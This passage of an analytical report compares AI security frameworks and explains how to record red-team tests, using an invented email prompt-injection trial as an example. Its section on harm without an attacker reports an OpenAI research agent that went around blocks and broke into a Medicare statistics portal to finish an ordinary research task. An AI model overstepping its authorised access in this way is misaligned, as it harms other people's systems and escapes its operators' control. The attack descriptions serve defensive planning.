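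ATLAS gives testers limited help in choosing varied wordings. Its sub-techniques for prompt injection describe how the malicious text reaches the model, not how it is worded. *SoK* (2026), which catalogues ways of constructing these attacks, found construction methods in only three named ATLAS techniques and in the list of strategies under LLM Jailbreak. A team could test all three prompt injection sub-techniques with the same sentence and learn very little about how its agent responds to other wordings.

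### What should a coverage entry record?

A coverage entry needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and see when the result is out of date. At a minimum, it should give the system and model version, the attacks, the number of trials, the success rate and the date. The example below is for an invented support agent that reads customers' emails.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Technique and procedure | Indirect prompt injection in an email from outside, aimed at sending out the customer list |
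| System | Support agent, build 4.2, with the exact model version, settings, standing instructions and tools |
| Controls | Input filter, version 7; email tool that accepts only company addresses |
| Attack set | 60 wordings by a tester who had studied the filter, with five runs of each in a new session |
| Definition of success | The mail log shows customer data going to an outside address |
| Trials and results | 300 trials; the model followed the instruction in 12 (4%); no data left the company |
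| 95% upper bound for data leaving | 1% if all 300 trials are independent; 5% if only the 60 wordings are |
| Effect on ordinary work | The agent completed 96 of 100 harmless tasks, compared with 98 without the controls |
| Date | 2 December 2026 |
| Repeat the test when | The model, instructions, tools or controls change |

The team should record both results. If the record showed only that no data left in 300 trials, a colleague might assume that the model had ignored the instructions in every email and decide that the address rule was unnecessary. The model actually followed them in 12 trials, and the rule prevented the leak. Only those 12 trials tested the rule, and 12 blocked attempts give an upper bound of 22% on its failure rate, so the team should also test the rule directly.

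When defining success, a team also has to specify how many attempts count as one trial. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare success rates that measure different things, such as one attempt per attack in one study and the best of many in another. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on one medical treatment with three-year survival on another. How the team judges success also matters, because a mail log can establish whether an email was sent, but a language model that grades chatbot answers may make mistakes.

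The test record should include the model's settings, because they can change how often individual prompts succeed even when the average stays about the same. In a test with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues raised the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. The average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but success rates varied much more from prompt to prompt.

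A company that rents its model from a provider should ask for a fixed version, because an update could invalidate the record without anyone noticing. It can also automatically run a smaller set of attacks whenever its developers change the product, as Wilson does for one ATLAS mitigation, and save the full test for larger changes.

The team can still colour its matrix from these records. Each cell should show the worst result among the procedures tested, because a low average can hide one attack that nearly always works. Techniques should be grey if nobody has tested them, or if they were last tested before a change to the model, tools or controls.

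## What do attack matrices leave out?

A team can test and record only the techniques it knows to look for, and most teams take those from a matrix. Critics say that ATLAS leaves out accidents, failures that arise between agents, harmful content, or attacks nobody has seen yet. Some of these gaps are real, but ATLAS changes so often that criticism soon goes out of date. For example, MITRE has added tactics for lateral movement and for command and control, so it would now be wrong to say that ATLAS lacks them.

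### Harm without an attacker

All 16 ATLAS tactic definitions begin with "The adversary". On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody has reported that an adversary was involved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the break-in the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

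The agent's instructions were an ordinary research question. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company teaches such models to find and interpret public information by asking them questions on many subjects. The question here was how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI expected the model to answer from published statistics, but the model had trouble finding them and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised.

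Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found that it could send commands to the Medicare portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says that the agent found a way around blocks on the site that were clearly telling it "no".

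OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. On 10 September it told the Australian authorities by email that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but at the end of the month it publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in between. The description of the task also comes from OpenAI, but the company had little reason to conceal an outside attacker, who would have taken some of the blame.

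Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could describe most of this with ATT&CK. The agent exploited a public-facing application, ran commands and looked through files, and the agency needs the same repairs whether the intruder was a person or a research model. ATLAS does not fully cover what happened on OpenAI's side. It has a technique for an attacker who gets an agent to misuse its tools, but none for an agent that misuses them to finish its own task. A filter for prompt injection would not have helped, because there was no injected prompt. OpenAI could have mapped every path an attacker might take into its systems and still missed this one, because it led out of those systems and into someone else's.

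The best defense of ATLAS is that many of its mitigations work even when there is no attacker. After the breach, OpenAI blocked live internet access in these research environments and gave its models stored copies of web pages instead. It also expanded its monitoring, which it says would now detect such activity and alert staff at once. ATLAS already recommends limiting an agent's tools and recording what the agent does.

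But a team decides how tight those limits should be by thinking about particular threats. If it worries only about attackers, it might see little danger in letting a research agent with no secrets browse the public web, and web access was enough to get this agent into the portal. Records help only if somebody reads them, and OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, following a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It began the review because its models had attacked another organisation, the AI platform Hugging Face, in July.

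Zenity's matrix seems more promising, because one of the three threat models that Zenity Labs had in mind was "Confused AI doing the wrong thing". The phrase, which comes without an explanation, could cover the Medicare case, although the agent doesn't seem to have been confused about what it was looking for. *AI Agents Attack Matrix* (mbrg, 2024) describes the matrix more narrowly, as a source on methods "used to target AI agents", and nobody targeted the agent in the Medicare case. The threat model gives contributors a reason to add such cases, but a defender shouldn't assume that the matrix covers them.

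Excessive agency, the third entry in OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications, fits the Medicare case better, because a system can have too much autonomy even when no one is trying to exploit it. A developer who applied this entry to the research agent would ask why a model that needs only published statistics can send arbitrary requests to a live government server.

### Failures among several agents

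Companies increasingly divide work among AI agents. One might plan a task, another query the customer database and a third send the emails. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compares 16 security frameworks on how well they deal with such systems. The paper responds to a request for information from NIST.

They started with an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems and had a generative AI model go through it part by part and propose threats, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an Nvidia certificate in agent systems checked these for plausibility. The final list has 193 main threats in nine categories, and each framework was scored on a three-point scale for every threat.

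Of the 16 frameworks, OWASP's agent security initiative scored highest, at 65.3%, ahead of ATLAS. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office did best on system development and operation. Nguyen and colleagues expected an average score of at least 2, but the average across all frameworks was 1.231 for non-determinism (agents may act differently on the same input) and 1.340 for data leakage. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

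OWASP's winning 65.3% may be an average score of 1.96 out of 3, which would also fall just short of the expected 2. It probably isn't the share of threats that OWASP covers, since the paper also reports that no framework covers a majority of any category. If Nguyen and colleagues did calculate the percentage from the average score, and 1 is the lowest score, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%.

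The choice of threats also biases the comparison against existing frameworks. The prompts required the AI model to explain why each threat differed from those in earlier documents, including NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI. This was a sensible way to avoid repetition, but a list of threats that existing frameworks left out will make those frameworks look incomplete. The scores are better evidence of which subjects need work than of how much protection each framework offers.

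Two of the threats show how far an attack matrix could help. In the first, a screen asks a person to approve "Schedule follow-up emails" without showing that the request uses five tools, one of which searches 50,000 customer records. When several agents are involved, there may be no single screen that shows everything the approval will set off. In the second, the software carries out a request if nobody answers within two hours, so an attacker submits one on a Friday evening.

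The Friday request would make a reasonable technique because it is something an attacker does. The vague approval screen is a design fault that can cause harm with no attacker present. ATLAS recommends human approval of agents' actions as a mitigation, and both examples show how that mitigation can fail. Non-determinism fits a matrix even less well because it is a property of the system, not an action. Part of ATLAS's shortfall therefore comes from its purpose, which is to catalogue what attackers do.

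ATLAS covers some attacks that spread between agents. Its case studies include Morris II, the malicious prompt that travels by email from one AI assistant to the next, and its definition of Lateral Movement describes agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary users. It also recommends separating an agent's components. An analyst can use these entries to follow a malicious instruction from a planning agent to an email agent. The entries are much less useful when two agents each behave acceptably but cause damage together, for instance when neither checks a customer's identity because each relies on the other to do it.

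### Cisco's criticism of ATLAS

Cisco, which sells network equipment and security products, published a rival framework in December 2025. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) say that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists each cover only part of the problem, and they rate the existing frameworks on seven dimensions. The right-hand column below compares their ratings of ATLAS with what ATLAS contained in July 2026.

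| Dimension | Cisco's rating of ATLAS | What ATLAS contained in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content safety | No | Jailbreaks and some kinds of harm, such as financial loss, but no catalogue of harmful content |
| AI security | Yes | Its main subject |
| Lifecycle scope | Partial | Labels for the phases of a system's life on mitigations, but not on techniques |
| Multiple agents and tools | No | Several techniques for misusing or poisoning an agent's tools, and less on agents that work together |
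| Multi-modal (images, sound and other data besides text) | No | Altered images, deepfakes and tampering with what a camera sees |
| Supply chain | Partial | Poisoned data, models and agent tools |
| Unified integration | No | Attacks on AI systems, without a matching account of safe behaviour |

Two of Cisco's ratings for ATLAS were already hard to defend when they were published. MITRE had added techniques focused on agents in September 2025, so "Partial" would have been fairer for multiple agents and tools, and Cisco gave that rating to both NIST and OWASP. The "No" for multi-modal attacks is even odder, because ATLAS already covered attacks on image recognition.

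Cisco gave its own framework "Yes" in all seven rows, which isn't surprising because several of the rows match the framework's design principles. A company that had set out to record real incidents might have included a row for evidence, where ATLAS would have done well because of its case studies and maturity grades.

The criticism about harmful content is accurate as a description. Cisco's framework lists 25 categories of harmful content alongside 40 attack techniques and 112 sub-techniques. Chang and colleagues argue that attacks and harmful content belong together because attackers combine them. Their example is an attacker who uses prompt injection to get past a content filter and steals training data at the same time.

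If somebody persuaded a shop's chatbot to write racist abuse, an analyst could record the jailbreak in ATLAS but would need another list, such as Cisco's, to classify what the chatbot wrote. The analyst would also need that second list if the chatbot insulted a customer without provocation.

MITRE could link its matrix to a separate list of the 25 kinds of content instead of adding them all to one very long table. A defence against a jailbreak is much the same whichever kind of content the attacker wants, but what counts as unacceptable depends on the product. A tool for crime novelists has to describe murders that a homework helper for children should leave out. The people who set those limits are seldom the people who investigate intrusions, so two linked lists would serve both groups better.

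Cisco also points to weaknesses in how companies manage AI. In its survey, only 33% had a formal plan for guiding employees through AI adoption, and 29% said they were fully equipped to deal with AI threats. Attack matrices don't cover the lack of a plan because it isn't an attack technique. ATLAS includes a few policy mitigations, but a team reaches them by starting from an attack. A team could work through the whole matrix without noticing that nobody is responsible for an agent the sales department installed last year.

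### Attacks nobody has seen yet

ATT&CK mostly records techniques that attackers have already used, so defenders usually can't learn about a technique from it until after an attack. Help Net Security's *PR3TACK preemptive framework maps threats before attackers use them* describes PR3TACK, an open catalogue of plausible techniques that nobody has observed in use. Vishal Thakur of the software company Atlassian built it, and it is still at version 0.1.

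It looks much like ATT&CK, with 17 tactics as columns and techniques beneath them. Some tactics, such as Execution and Persistence, have familiar names. Others are new:

- Pre-Positioning covers preparations made long before an attack, such as adding dormant malicious code to an open-source project.
- Resilience Erosion covers attempts to weaken a victim's ability to recover, for example by corrupting its backups.
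- Governance Subversion covers the manipulation of purchasing, policy and technical standards. In one entry, attackers register as a trusted supplier and keep that position for later use.
- Cognitive Manipulation covers tricks on the analysts themselves, such as sending so many false alarms that they stop paying attention.
- Digital Exhaust Manipulation covers feeding defenders misleading logs and threat reports.

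PR3TACK's case against ATT&CK is weaker than it looks. One of its main examples is a method the Revix ransomware family has already used to shut down all of a victim's virtual machines. Help Net Security reports that the method caused real harm but remained missing from ATT&CK. If so, ATT&CK was slow or incomplete, and the remedy would be to report real attacks faster, which doesn't require imagining new ones.

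The argument has even less force against ATLAS, which accepts techniques that only researchers have carried out. The two projects rank evidence differently, though.

| Evidence | PR3TACK | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Working code that proves the attack possible | High priority | Feasible or demonstrated, depending on how realistic the test was |
| Technical reasoning that nobody has tested | Medium priority | Not enough for any grade |
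| Academic research | Low priority | Feasible, if the research showed that the technique works |

For AI, PR3TACK would therefore mainly add the untested ideas in its middle row. Such ideas can be valuable. Somebody who reasoned in 2021 that a model with access to email might obey a stranger's message would have been right well before anyone could demonstrate it on a commercial product. But people can imagine endless attacks, and these are hard to disprove because an attack that hasn't happened yet may still happen. A catalogue that includes untested ideas needs a rule for removing entries as well as for adding them.

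For now, PR3TACK is of little direct use to a team that protects an AI system. The techniques that Help Net Security describes concern firmware, suppliers and logs, and the recommended defences, such as supplier checks and firmware verification, are familiar. Its new tactics are more useful as prompts for discussion, such as whether an attacker could use a flood of harmless requests to wear down the person who approves an agent's actions.

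### Which question does each tool answer best?

An attack matrix is one of several ways to organise AI security, and other tools focus on much of what it leaves out.

| Tool | What it lists | The question it answers best |
|---|---|---|
| Attack matrix, such as ATLAS | Methods that attackers use, by goal | How could an attack proceed, and where could we interrupt it? |
| OWASP's lists for language models and for agents | The most serious risks, in order | What should developers check first? |
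| NIST's taxonomy | Classes of attack, by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities | What does this attack require, and which other attacks resemble it? |
| AI Defense Matrix | Things to protect, and ways of protecting them | What have we left unprotected, and who is responsible for it? |

OWASP's lists are the easiest to use because they are short. A developer can read ten entries in an afternoon and check a product against them before release. The entries describe weaknesses the developer can fix, such as excessive agency, whereas many ATLAS techniques happen on the attacker's own computer. Because each list has only ten entries, it can't show how one weakness leads to another. If a customer-support agent sent its customer records to a stranger, an investigator could use OWASP's lists to help explain why the agent was vulnerable, but ATLAS would be better for reconstructing what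 happened between the first email and the last.

The strength of NIST's taxonomy is that it describes the attacker precisely. In one test of the filter PIGuard, attackers could see how confident the filter was in each decision, and in another they couldn't. Both tests belong in the same ATLAS cell, but NIST's categories separate them by what the attacker knows. This makes the taxonomy a good source of terms for test reports. It is less suitable as a checklist, and NIST says that its terminology and definitions aren't meant to be exhaustive.

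The AI Defense Matrix starts from what an organisation owns. Zeltser, in *Making Sense of Security for AI*, describes how he and Sounil Yu designed it as a companion to Yu's earlier matrix for conventional security. Its eight rows are kinds of asset:

- platforms that run or train models
- AI tools for coding and for coordinating agents
- code that AI has written
- traffic to and from AI services
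- models
- training data
- data in use, such as prompts, searchable documents and agents' memories
- agents' identities, including their credentials and permissions

The six columns are Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover, taken from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security. For each of the 48 cells, a team asks whether it has any process or technology that does the job. Zeltser recommends starting with Govern, where the organisation decides on ownership, policy and how much risk it will accept, and where it should discover any agent that nobody is responsible for.

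The asset rows also cover problems that no attacker causes. In the row for AI-written code, a team has to consider that an assistant may produce an insecure program by mistake. The Recover column is also useful because it leads a team to think about repair before it has a particular attack in mind. In the row for data in use, the team would ask whether anyone could find and remove a false entry in an agent's memory. A team working from ATLAS would ask this only after deciding that AI Agent Context Poisoning applied to its system.

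The AI Defense Matrix is vaguer than ATLAS about what the defences have to withstand. A company could fill the cell for protecting data in use with an input filter and never learn that tailored attacks get past most filters. It could also easily mark all 48 cells as covered without testing anything. Zeltser suggests that vendors map their own products to the cells, which helps buyers compare products but gives vendors a reason to claim as many cells as they can.

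A company introducing a support agent could begin with the AI Defense Matrix to identify what the agent interacts with and who is responsible for each part. ATLAS is then the better guide to how someone could attack those parts. OWASP's lists are most useful to developers while they build the product, and NIST's terms are most useful to testers when they describe what their imagined attacker could see and do.

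The company should also ask what the agent might do to somebody else's systems during an ordinary task. The AI Defense Matrix covers the organisation's own assets, and the Medicare portal didn't belong to OpenAI. OpenAI now addresses this risk by keeping its research models off the live internet, but it adopted that rule only after the breach.
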